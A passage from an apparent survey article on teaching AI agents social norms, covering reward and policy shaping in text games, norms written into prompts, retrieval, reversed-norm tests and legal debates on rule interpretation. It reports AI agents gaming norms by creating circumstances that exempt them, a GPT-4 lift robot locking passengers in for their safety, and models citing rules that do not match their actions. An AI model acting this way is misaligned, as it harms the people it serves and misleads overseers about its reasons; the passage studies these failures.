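Agents with this reward hardly ever helped anyone in the post office. The formula suggests this is because helping a customer earns nothing from the game, so the reward is zero whatever score it is multiplied by. The agent with policy shaping helped much more often, but collected only about 40% of the best score.

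In another world, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route is shorter. The agents with reward shaping almost always took the peaceful route, while the one with policy shaping did so less consistently. This was partly due to the classifier, which scored descriptions of the actions written by crowdworkers. One set of descriptions led to a mixture of peaceful and violent behaviour. The classifier rated shooting the robbers slightly better than getting them to surrender, and walking south worse than beating an informant, as measured by the gap between its average scores.

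A reward can also come from a text that people can read. In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) gave an agent one short example story, such as one about someone who has breakfast and showers before work. A program breaks the story into facts like "you, drink, coffee", and the agent earns a bonus whenever it makes one of them true in the game. Someone who wonders why the agent showers before leaving can trace the bonus to a phrase in the story. However, a story covers one task, while the comic's norms are supposed to apply to any task.

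For Jiminy Cricket, Hendrycks and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa that they had trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. Their policy shaping works as follows:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ if f(a) > τ, and otherwise Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a)

Q(c, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in context c, f(a) is the norm model's score for how immoral the action is, and τ is the threshold above which the action is penalized. The penalty γ is 10, which is large enough to effectively ban the action. If taking a painting has an estimated value of 4 and examining it has a value of 1, the penalty lowers the value of taking it to −6, so the agent examines it instead.

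The table compares this method with reward shaping, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. Immorality is the total severity of harm to others in one run. The baseline is CALM, a text-game agent from 2020.

| Method | Source of moral judgement | Immorality | Share of game score earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | none | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping | ETHICS model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
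| Policy shaping | ETHICS model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward shaping | the games' own labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping | the games' own labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

According to the paper's text, policy shaping with the ETHICS model reduced immorality by 64%, but a fall from 3.13 to 1.90 is a 39% reduction. The 64% figure appears to come from dividing the difference by 1.90 instead of 3.13.

With perfect labels for which actions were immoral, policy shaping stopped nearly all of them, while reward shaping left a good deal of harm, probably because the game's points can outweigh reward shaping's penalty of 0.5 but rarely policy shaping's penalty of 10. The ETHICS model was much less reliable than the labels. Its input was only a sentence such as "I take the painting", without the scene, so it had no information about whose painting it was. One advantage of reward shaping is that it can take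 an action's consequences into account.

### Filtering the actions an agent considers

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes GALAD, an agent that uses action filtering. Its norm model is Delphi, which can judge an action in context. Running such a large model at every step would take too much computation, and *Zork I* allows about 100 trillion commands per step. The researchers therefore used Delphi beforehand to teach a model roughly one hundredth its size which commands to suggest.

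The small model, a version of GPT-2, learned from roughly 690,000 examples taken from transcripts of other text games. Each example pairs a context c with a command a that a player gave. Ordinary training would minimise −log P(a | c), the same kind of loss as in Delphi's own training. GALAD gives each example a weight that depends on Delphi:

L = λ(1 − P(bad | c, a)) × (−log P(a | c))

Here λ is a constant and P(bad | c, a) is Delphi's probability that action a is bad in context c. Suppose λ is 1 and players in a stranger's house typed both "take jewels" and "knock on door". If the small model gives each command a probability of 0.1, the ordinary loss for each is about 2.3. If Delphi's probability of "bad" is 0.95 for taking the jewels and 0.05 for knocking, the weighted losses are about 0.12 and 2.19, so knocking counts 19 times as much in training.

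The weight never becomes negative, so training does not directly lower the probability of the theft command. The model learns very little from that example, and probability shifts to other commands. This makes the filter soft, so the model can still suggest stealing the jewels.

During play, the small model suggests a list of commands, and a separate network learns to choose among them using only the game's points. To change a norm in this design, an engineer would have to retrain Delphi, score the transcripts again, retrain the small model and then retrain the agent on each game. With policy shaping, the engineer can look up which actions the norm model marked down at a given step, but in GALAD the small model never suggests most of the commands that the filter made rare.

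### How much the harm fell

Ammanabrolu and colleagues compared GALAD with earlier agents and with variants of itself. Their harmfulness score includes harm to the player and does not account for severity, so their numbers differ from those above even for the same agents.

| Agent | Harmfulness | Completion | Harm per percentage point completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, no norm model | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
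| Policy shaping with the ETHICS model | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| The same, also trained on GALAD's transcripts | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| GALAD with reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45% | 0.63 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54% | 0.38 |
| GALAD with policy shaping by the games' labels | 0.45 | 3.52% | 0.13 |

The paper's headline 25% reduction in harmful behaviour refers to harm relative to completion, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Raw harm fell by about 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26. The 4% gain in task performance is also relative, and amounts to 0.14 percentage points.

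The comparison with the 1.48 agent may also understate how much GALAD reduces harm, because that agent had learned from fewer transcripts. GALAD's harm score was 42% lower than the 2.16 of the agent trained on the same transcripts. The extra transcripts evidently made agents better at the games but more harmful, presumably because people often steal when they play text adventures.

Adding reward shaping to GALAD cut completion by about a third and increased harm. Adding policy shaping made both slightly worse. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that these methods make an agent pursue two goals at once, which adds noise to its learning. But the added shaping used a smaller version of Delphi, so weaker judgments may explain part of the result.

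Policy shaping with the games' own labels reduced harm to 0.45 and barely changed completion. GALAD could therefore have made about the same limited progress without most of its remaining harm. An agent trained to favour commands that Delphi rated as bad completed 3.49%, so misbehaving did not improve completion.

But every agent in the table completed less than 4% of the games. Finishing them requires some harm, and even the expert walkthroughs, which include few unnecessary immoral actions, score 14.12 on Hendrycks and colleagues' immorality scale. The agents' low completion rates may be the only reason that behaving better didn't appear to reduce their progress.

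Later results with more successful agents support this suspicion. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with labelled choices. An agent trained only for points scored 29.7 and committed 62% more ethical violations than an agent that chose at random. The researchers then steered the finished agent with classifiers for attributes such as killing and deception, which had learned from the labels of other games in the collection, not from a norm corpus. Each action's new probability is a weighted average:

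π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

With α at 0.5, violations fell to about the level of random play, but the score fell to 15.6. An agent trained with a norm penalty throughout scored 27.7, with about 6% more violations than random play, probably because it had time to find other ways to earn points. The advantage of steering after training is that someone can change α, or replace the classifier for killing, without retraining the agent.

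### Do people agree that the actions were harmful?

Ammanabrolu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 210 labelled moments from the games, with five workers for each. The workers agreed with the good-or-bad label only 67% of the time. They matched the full label, including who was affected and how severely, 24% of the time.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the students attached the labels. They attached each label to a line of code, so it applies regardless of earlier events in the game, and breaking into a house is always labeled bad. The crowdworkers had read the 15 previous turns and could take the circumstances into account. In effect, the test scores agents by rules without exceptions, so an agent that broke in to rescue someone would lose marks.

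With a third of the labels in dispute, a fall from 1.48 to 1.26 is weak evidence that people would find GALAD's play less harmful. The score of 0.45 has the same limitation because it measures how well an agent can satisfy these labels.

### What has replaced this design

Language models can now play the same games without game-specific training or a separate norm model. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through the 25 games on average, and 70.0% with the official hint booklets. Models that made more progress did not always do more harm. Grok 4 got less far than GPT-5 without hints (31.2%) but had a much higher harm score (30.4 compared with 17.2). These figures are not comparable with GALAD's because *TextQuests* measured progress and harm differently.

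If the agent is itself a language model, the simplest way to give it a norm is to write it in the prompt. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this directly with learning from penalties. In its simulated cafés and shops, a newcomer has to complete a task while following an arbitrary norm, such as a ban on certain exits. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a visible red X. Reinforcement learning agents, trained on each norm for a million steps with a penalty for violations, completed the task without a violation in 8.0% or 12.7% of cases, depending on the type of network. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of cases when it had to work out the norm from what it saw, and in 90.7% when the norm was in its prompt.

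The penalties also interfered with the task, as reward shaping did in GALAD. One network achieved all its goals without penalties for violations or collisions, but only 10.7% of them with penalties.

Language models do not always follow unstated norms. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models everyday goals in 550 simulated scenes. The models reached 67.4% of the goals but complied with the relevant unstated norm, such as using a crosswalk, in only 24.7% of cases. Stating the rule improved compliance. For one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, adding five norms retrieved from NormBank helped less than describing the relevant details of the scene. That model's main difficulty seems to have been noticing that a norm applied.

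Norm-based rewards are still in use where a few principles cover the task. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), agents played a game between pedestrians and vehicles. An agent with extra rewards for three principles, including being predictable, did about as well as a language model given the same principles, while an agent with only the task reward did worse. Researchers also train language models themselves with rewards. *MoralReason* (2025) describes rewarding a model for following a chosen moral theory. This training shifted the model's answers to new dilemmas towards utilitarian or duty-based reasoning, but worked less well for virtue ethics.

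An agent that learns from reward can also learn to game norms, for example by creating circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Delphi accepts shouting in a library that is on fire, so an agent rewarded for shouting could learn to start a fire first.

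## Do models follow norms that are put in front of them?

Training a model on norms makes it hard to find out which norm, if any, produced an answer. The alternative is to condition the model on norms by putting the written norm in its input each time it is used. The norm stays readable, and anyone can change it without retraining the model. How much this helps depends on whether the model follows the norm.

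A norm can get into the prompt in three ways:

- A person supplies it. For example, the manager of a building full of night-shift workers adds "People here sleep until 3pm, so noise at noon is rude" to a home assistant's instructions.
- A system retrieves it. A search program compares the situation with the entries in a norm corpus and copies the closest ones into the prompt.
- A model writes it. One model reads the situation and produces a norm, and the same model or another one then answers with that norm in view.

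When a norm is supplied or retrieved, the model reads the entry itself, so a correction takes effect the next time that entry appears in a prompt. People can also read a norm that a model writes and catch a bad one before the answer is sent. But the model generates that norm from its weights, so correcting its training corpus has no effect until someone retrains it, as with Delphi.

### Norms that a model writes

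The best-known early systems had a model write the norm. In *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) wanted chatbots to object when a user says something alarming. GPT-3 and two other chatbots gave replies that condoned the statement "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone". The researchers collected 58,000 conversations in which GPT-3 wrote the troubling speaker's lines. Crowdworkers chose or wrote a rule-of-thumb, such as "You should look out for others", and based their replies on it. The conversations contain 160,000 different rules, many of them from Social Chemistry 101.

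Kim and colleagues trained two models on these conversations. Canary rates how much caution a conversation needs and writes the rules that apply. Prost writes replies, and one version of it writes a rule first. Writing a rule helped Prost only a little. Crowdworkers preferred the replies with a rule in 29.6% of comparisons and those without in 21.9%, and called the rest a tie. Rules helped GPT-3 more, which had not been trained on the conversations. Judges preferred its replies two to three times as often when Canary's rules were in the prompt.

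The researchers kept Canary separate so that when norms change, developers could update it without modifying the chatbot. This makes updates less work, but developers still have to retrain Canary, which sometimes wrote irrelevant rules.

In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) used rules to describe chatbots' replies after the fact. The corpus has 38,000 pairs of a question and a chatbot's reply, with 99,000 distinct rules. Three workers read each pair, and each wrote a rule explaining what was right or wrong with the reply, noted whether the reply agreed with the rule, and wrote a better answer. The researchers then trained models to write such rules for new replies. On a five-point scale for relevance, the best model's rules averaged 4.02, the workers' own rules 4.03, and rules copied from the most similar pair in the corpus 3.65. Still, raters found nearly 28%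 of the best model's rules irrelevant.

The models in both projects are now obsolete, but later work has kept the idea of building conversations around written norms. *NormGenesis* used GPT-4.1 to turn each of the 360 norms into short scenes and then into conversations, 10,800 in total across the three languages. In a third of the conversations people follow the norm, in a third someone breaks it, and in a third someone breaks it and then repairs the damage. The most common order of repair in the English conversations was explanation, apology and compensation, while the Korean ones most often began with empathy. Because GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, these patterns reflect how it portrays each culture as much as how people behave.

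GPT-4o did the automatic grading for *NormGenesis*, and people checked samples. In a blind comparison on 100 troubling openings from ProsocialDialog, human judges preferred a model trained on the *NormGenesis* conversations to one trained on NormDial, an earlier collection, 82% of the time. *NormGenesis* attributes this preference to its repair conversations, but the two collections differ in many other ways.

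In this design, the norms are not in the prompt when someone uses the model, so changing one norm would mean regenerating about 30 conversations and retraining the model.

### Norms that a person supplies

Models follow a supplied norm much more reliably than they did a few years ago. *NormAd* (2024) tested whether models could judge everyday etiquette in 75 countries, using prompts that described the local norm in varying detail. The models it tested struggled at every level of detail.

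*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 9,000 scenes in which a request makes sense only with a norm in mind. For example, someone who asks for "the mug" wants a clean one when serving drinks and a dirty one when washing up. On average, the models picked the intended object 44.1% of the time without a list of norms and 70.5% with one. GPT-4.1 improved from 59.6% to 99.6%.

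These scores measure rule-following better than they measure agreement with people. A program generated the scenes from 51 originals and set the answers in advance. When people judged the originals, they chose only the intended object in 31% to 65% of cases, depending on the norm.

Planning a series of actions is harder than picking an object. In simulated scenes from Zhao and colleagues, stating the exact rule raised three models' compliance with the norm from 24.7% of cases to 63.8%. For washing used dishes, compliance rose from zero to 42.7%. When the rule was stated, the models overlooked the norm less often, but they more often gave up either the task or the norm for the sake of the other. Such failures rose from 6.8% of all trials to 21.9%.

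### Retrieval can find the wrong norm

Nobody can supply every norm by hand, so a large corpus needs a search program. A common method converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If q is the vector for the situation and n is the vector for a norm, their similarity is:

sim(q, n) = (q · n) / (|q| × |n|)

The program copies the norms with the highest similarity into the prompt, but these may not be the relevant ones. For "I want to make a smoothie at 5am", the most similar norms could easily be about sharing food or cleaning the blender, while the norm that matters is about people who are asleep.

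In Zhang and colleagues' NORMCRAFT system, one model writes norms for another. They compared generated norms with retrieved ones, and the table shows how often an answer reflected the reference norm. CultureBank, like SafeWorld, is a set of questions about customs in different countries. The same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote all the answers, and GPT-5.6-Luna graded them.

| Norms in the prompt | SafeWorld | CultureBank |
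|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 81.3% |
| Three retrieved by keyword | 50.9% | 45.3% |
| Three retrieved by meaning | 49.1% | 50.1% |
| Written by an untrained model | 72.7% | 67.7% |
| Written by NORMCRAFT's trained model | 76.8% | 81.6% |

Retrieval made the answers worse, and drastically worse on CultureBank, probably because the store was small. It held statements derived from 610 norms for 124 countries and regions, or about five norms each, so it probably contained nothing suitable for many questions. The program returned three statements anyway, and these seem to have led the model away from answers it would otherwise have gotten right. A larger store would help, as would a program that returns nothing when no entry fits.

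The trained norm writer improved the SafeWorld results of all 14 answering models tested, by 13.5 to 36.4 percentage points. Models that have already learned the norms have less to gain. On a multiple-choice social studies test, the largest model's score fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. GPT-5.6-Luna's grading of the SafeWorld answers seems sound, because when two people scored 200 of them, their average for each system was within nine points of its average, and usually much closer.

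Giving a model access to a large corpus of norms does not ensure that it follows them. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the five closest entries from NormBank's 150,000 norms, compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A plain description of the relevant objects and people, with no norm, raised it to 67.1%, almost as much as stating the exact rule (70.4%). The researchers did not check whether the retrieved entries were relevant, so the small gain could be due to poor search results, gaps in NormBank or Gemini's failure to use the entries.

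Rezaei and colleagues had more success with retrieval from their own video benchmark. Their system has a model describe the scene, then looks up norms from similar scenes. GPT-4o chose both the right action and the right justification for 5 of 11 robot videos with five retrieved examples and for 1 without them, while people did so for 8. Eleven videos are too few to measure the benefit, but searching by the details of the scene makes sense given Gemini's results.

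Duplicates in a corpus matter here too, because after someone deletes a bad rule, the program may retrieve a paraphrase of it.

### When the norms in the prompt conflict

A good search will often return norms that conflict. In one example from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a chatbot says it smokes marijuana to relax and that this helps its anxiety. The rules for this reply include "Breaking the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs". Both are relevant, so a better search would not remove the conflict. If the prompt does not say which rule takes priority, the one the model follows depends on what it learned in training.

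NORMCRAFT has no mechanism for resolving such conflicts either, and it gives no estimate of how confident the norm writer is.

When two norms conflict, a person can write down which takes priority as another norm. Two of the nine types of scene that Abrams and colleagues used contain such a conflict, such as whether to clear up a hazard or a dirty item first, where the stated priority is the hazard. GPT-4.1 scored 99.6% with the list of norms, or about 36 errors in 9,000 scenes, so it must have resolved nearly all of these conflicts as intended. This works for a short list, but nobody could rank 292,000 rules against each other.

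### Reversing the norm

Most of these experiments add a correct norm and check whether the answers improve. That is weak evidence that the model follows what it reads, because the norm may only remind it of something it already knew. A better test reverses the norm and keeps everything else the same. If x is the situation, n the norm, n⁻ its reverse and B the behaviour that n calls for, the influence of the written norm is:

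influence = P(B | x, n) − P(B | x, n⁻)

A model that ignores the norm scores 0, however good its manners, and one that always obeys scores 1.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 9,261 scenes from 75 countries. In one scene, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The true norm is that people don't open gifts immediately, and the reversed norm is that they do. The model has to advise the host. The table shows how often the advice matched the true norm, as judged by two language models that were not told which norm the prompt contained. Human annotators agreed with these judges about 86% of the time.

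| Prompt, besides the scene | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and reversed norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

The difference between the bottom two rows, which measures the influence of the written norm, is 75 points for Llama, 77 for Gemma and 53 for Qwen. Giving the models the true norm as well as the country improved their answers by only 21 to 34 points, so a test without the reversed norm would have greatly understated how much the written norm controls the answer.

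Two other projects use reversed norms to distinguish following a norm from a model's default behaviour. *SCENE* (2026), a test of behaviour in group chats that is unrelated to NormBank's scheme of the same name, pairs each norm with its opposite, such as concise answers and elaborate ones, so a model that is always brief passes only one. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) removes the names of cultures from 15 norms and reverses parts of them, producing instructions such as "Pay respect to children in all situations".

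The high influence helps people who edit a norm corpus, because changing a sentence usually changes the model's answer in the intended direction. But the models also followed false norms, so faulty entries in the corpus can affect their answers too.

The effect of a norm also depended on the words around it. When the prompt attributed the reversed norm to a guide to local customs, the three models gave the right advice only 5% to 7.5% of the time. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, Qwen gave the right advice 91% of the time, up from 48% in the same sample without the doubt. Putting the norm before the country instead of after it made all three models much more resistant to the reversed norm. Editors therefore need to see the whole prompt to predict a norm's effect.

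Models were also more likely to follow a norm when the country was named. Outside the English-speaking countries, they followed a true norm that went against their default answer in 61% to 67% of cases without the country's name, and in 88% to 92% with it. A manager writing a norm for one building should probably name the building.

After Arif and colleagues trained the models on examples in which the right response was to correct a false norm, the models gave the right advice 85% to 93% of the time despite a reversed norm. However, their accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points when the norm was true, and they became less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scene.

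This trade-off is a problem for written norms because a norm that contradicts what a model knows may be an error or a real local exception, and the model can't tell which from its general knowledge. Training a model to distrust surprising norms makes it less likely to follow them in the cases where a written norm is most useful. A record of who wrote each norm and where it applies would give the model a better reason to accept or reject it. All three models are small by current standards, and larger ones may weigh such evidence better.

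### Does the cited norm explain the answer?

A decision is much easier to trace to a norm when the norm is in the prompt than when the model learned it in training. To find out whether a norm in the prompt mattered, someone can remove it and ask again, whereas Delphi would have to be retrained. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the norm, or it may have followed the norm but would have given the same answer without it. Reversing the norm shows whether it can change the answer.

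Arif and colleagues also checked this inside the models. A language model draws on earlier words through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention to the norm while the model wrote its answer, but left the prompt unchanged. When the prompt contained a reversed norm, blocking attention to it raised the share of right answers from 18.0% to 58.0% for Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% for Gemma. The higher figures are close to the results with no norm in the prompt. The written norm had therefore caused the wrong answers, and the models had kept their knowledge of the country.

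When given a reversed norm, each model explained its advice as the custom of the country in at least 93% of its answers. A user would assume the model was drawing on knowledge about Indonesia, but the advice usually came from a false sentence in the prompt. The user could identify that source from a log of the prompt, but not from the answer alone.

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) reversed norms during training instead. They trained three models on rules about fairness from Social Chemistry 101, and trained separate copies on reversed rules written by GPT-5-mini. When the copy of Llama trained on reversed rules had to choose between revealing and concealing something, 85% of its stated reasons were about self-interest, such as protecting someone's reputation. The reversed training scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the originals, so the two training sets differed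 in more than the direction of the rules.

An instruction in the prompt could override this training. When instructed to be honest and fair, the same copy gave only reasons that appealed to moral principles. An instruction in the opposite direction made 85% of the original Llama's reasons self-interested. These figures come from only about 20 hand-coded answers per condition.

Nguyen and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether the rule a model stated matched the action it chose. GPT-5-mini found a conflict between rule and action in 1.4% of the original Llama's answers, and in 25.2% after training on the unreversed rules. Training on norms may therefore have made the model's stated rules a worse guide to its actions. But the two judges agreed only weakly on this measure (0.25 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), so the size of the increase is uncertain.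 Even if the stated rule always matched the action, the model might have chosen the action first and found a rule to fit it afterwards.

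## Is plain language less brittle than a fixed formal vocabulary?

A formal rule can fail because its vocabulary lacks a needed symbol, because its author forgot an exception, or because the system mislabels the situation. Writing the rule in plain language largely solves the first problem. How well it handles the other two depends on the model that interprets the rule.

### Words that were missing from the menus

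NormBank provides a rare measurement of how often a fixed vocabulary is insufficient, because its workers could either pick a condition from a menu or type their own. Ziems and colleagues found that about 94% of the constraints fitted the structure of their scheme, for example "the person's role is …". The ready-made values for filling the blank were insufficient much more often than the structure was.

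| Kind of constraint | Share for which workers typed their own value |
|---|---|
| What else someone is doing | 59% |
| Attribute of a person | 33% |
| Environment | 27% |
| Role | 9% |

A casino has a limited number of kinds of staff and customers, so a list of roles can be nearly complete, but the range of things people might be doing there is almost unlimited.

If the menus had been the whole vocabulary, a worker who couldn't find a condition would have had to choose the nearest option or leave the condition out. Leaving it out makes a rule broader. Suppose the menu had lacked "bothered by smoke" when the worker wrote the entry about the cigar in the limousine. The formula would have become:

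(¬youngChild(other) ∧ adult(smoker) ∧ ¬smokingForbidden) → okay(smokeCigar)

This approves the cigar wherever the full entry did, and also next to an adult who can't stand smoke.

About 126,000 of NormBank's 408,000 constraints have a value that workers typed in because it was not on the menus. If these were scattered at random over entries with 2.63 constraints each, about 38% of entries (0.69^2.63) would have needed only menu values. If workers had been limited to the menus, the other six in ten would have lost or distorted a condition. The real loss would probably have been smaller, since some workers must have typed many more values than others, and some typed values were presumably synonyms for menu options. But the menus were very large by the standards of formal systems.

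One defense of formal vocabularies is that they can grow. Ziems and colleagues expanded NormBank's vocabulary with workers' terms and a new category for formal limits on who may attend a place and how they may behave. The collection ended up with 63,000 different constraints. A robot planner, however, would need a detector for each constraint as well as a name.

A missing symbol is no longer much of a problem for someone writing norms for a language model, but the description of the scene may still omit the fact that the symbol would have represented.

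### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued about forgotten exceptions for much longer than engineers have. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning from a "penumbra of debatable cases". Better drafting cannot remove the penumbra, because people keep inventing things, such as electric scooters, that resemble the standard case in some ways but not others. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language open texture, and Hart applied the term to legal rules.

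Hart also described a bad way to deal with the penumbra. A judge thinks of a typical vehicle, picks out three of its features and treats them as a definition. In logical notation, the result is:

vehicle(x) ↔ usedOnLand(x) ∧ carriesPerson(x) ∧ selfPropelled(x)

This definition bans a child's electric toy car from the park but allows bicycles. Leaving "vehicle" undefined is no better, because the formula then doesn't determine whether roller skates are allowed until somebody decides whether they count as vehicles.

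Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied that even the core is uncertain. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck works perfectly, so it is a vehicle in the ordinary sense and by the three-part definition, but it wouldn't threaten anyone walking in the park. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose.

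The main advantage of a sentence over a formula is that a reader with common sense can infer its purpose. If they guess that the rule protects people from traffic, they can allow the truck to stay and an ambulance to enter. The same reader would let the hungry patient run the blender at 5am, or at least look for a quieter way to feed them. A planner can't infer the purpose, because it treats "vehicle" only as a label that is true or false.

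But a reader who is free to add sensible exceptions can also add duties that nobody intended. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids harming people or letting them come to harm through inaction. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. It let them out after being told that time had passed, reasoning that further confinement risked doing more harm than good. Each step follows from a possible reading of "through inaction", but the building's owner would hardly have predicted it from the text.

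Schauer sees the deeper disagreement between Hart and Fuller as one about formality, or how closely a legal system should follow the wording of its rules when doing so leads to a poor result. Legal systems can differ on this, and so can the designers of AI systems. If the designers don't choose, the outcome depends on how the model reads rules by default. He et al. measured these defaults in five models. They told each model to read a rule either narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose, and examined the cases where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts. With neither instruction, all five models favoured the broad reading on average, but this varied by rule. For instance, most of them read a ban on offending non-western cultural traditions narrowly.

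### Detection moves into the model

In a formal system, detecting the facts and applying the rule are separate steps. Engineers can test a sound detector on a thousand recordings, count how often it confuses a hairdryer with a blender, and replace it without changing the rule. When the rule is a plain-language sentence, a single model usually decides whether anyone is asleep, whether a blender counts as loud and whether the patient's hunger matters, and then gives one verdict. If the verdict is wrong, it is hard to tell which judgement caused the error.

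The model may well make fewer mistakes than a set of fixed detectors, particularly about things the engineers never thought of. But Gemini 3 Pro's trouble noticing the relevant facts in Zhao and colleagues' scenes suggests that misdetection is still a weakness. The model can also misread the rule, which is a source of error that a formula doesn't have, and several recent experiments measure it.

### The same rule in different words

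Delphi's answers about human rights shifted when "have" became "should have", but those wordings differ in meaning. A fair test of sensitivity to wording has to keep the meaning fixed. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran such a test on models that read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then label the actions safe or unsafe. They rewrote the policy by rearranging its sentences, by swapping words of equal force ("must not" for "is prohibited from"), or by moving its exceptions to the front. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved six features, including the policy's scope and its exceptions.

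Models sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers subtracted that rate:

extra flips = P(verdict changes after rewriting) − P(verdict changes on a repeat)

As a contrast, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which ought to change many verdicts.

| Model | Changes on a repeat | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites | Extra flips, exceptions moved | Changes under the lenient policy |
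|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The paper gives 9.1% as the largest effect, although its detailed results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when only the sentence structure changed. In the four smaller models, the lenient policy changed about four to eight times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, even without subtracting the changes that occur on a repeat. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the models react to meaningless rewrites and to real changes of policy with "comparable strength". Across all five models, 515 of the 516 changes under the lenient policy went in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe, so someone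 who relaxes a plain-language rule can be fairly sure which way the verdicts will move.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the comparison, showed no extra flips. Sensitivity to paraphrase may therefore be mostly a weakness of small models, though one large model and two short policies are limited evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol still changed its verdict in 6.3% of repeats of identical prompts, even with the randomness setting at zero.

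Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. This is awkward for norm corpora because a record of who wrote a norm and when would help a model weigh it, but might also make the norm look more official and lead the model to apply it more strictly.

If a model's verdicts stay the same when a rule is reworded, it may have understood the rule or, more worryingly, it may be ignoring it. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) found something close to the latter in five models that check compliance with regulations in 20 fields. Their verdicts rarely changed when the researchers removed the rule, replaced it with one from an unrelated field or reversed its obligations. With an unrelated or reversed rule, four of the models still gave the verdict that was correct under the original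 rule about 80% to 90% of the time, while the fifth performed at chance throughout. The four had evidently learned what violations usually look like. These were small models from 2024, such as Qwen2.5-7B, but other small models have readily followed reversed norms, so the task and the prompt must matter a great deal.

Wording may not be the largest influence in a prompt. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording the questions shifted models' preferences by a statistically significant amount in 10% of comparisons, while changing the description of where the model was deployed did so in 37%.

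### Different readers of one rule

Two models can also interpret the same words differently. He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's AI model Claude. A constitution here is a written list of principles that developers use to train or guide a language model. Five open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba judged whether chatbot replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

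Those numbers sound worse than they are, because a single dissenter among five is enough to break the consensus. If each model independently departs from a shared yes-or-no answer with probability e, then:

P(no consensus) = 1 − (1 − e)⁵ − e⁵

A rule can lack consensus half the time when e is only about 0.13, meaning that each model gives the usual answer in 87% of cases. For a rule to lack consensus 85% of the time, e has to be about 0.32, and the verdict then depends heavily on which model someone uses.

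Part of the trouble is probably that the rules don't state when they apply. A reply with a recipe for lentil soup expresses no desire about humanity, and a model can reasonably treat that as either compliance or a violation. Constraints like NormBank's would help.

He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell the models how to interpret the rule, using 12 strategies such as reading it narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy, where P(y) is the share of models that give verdict y:

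H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

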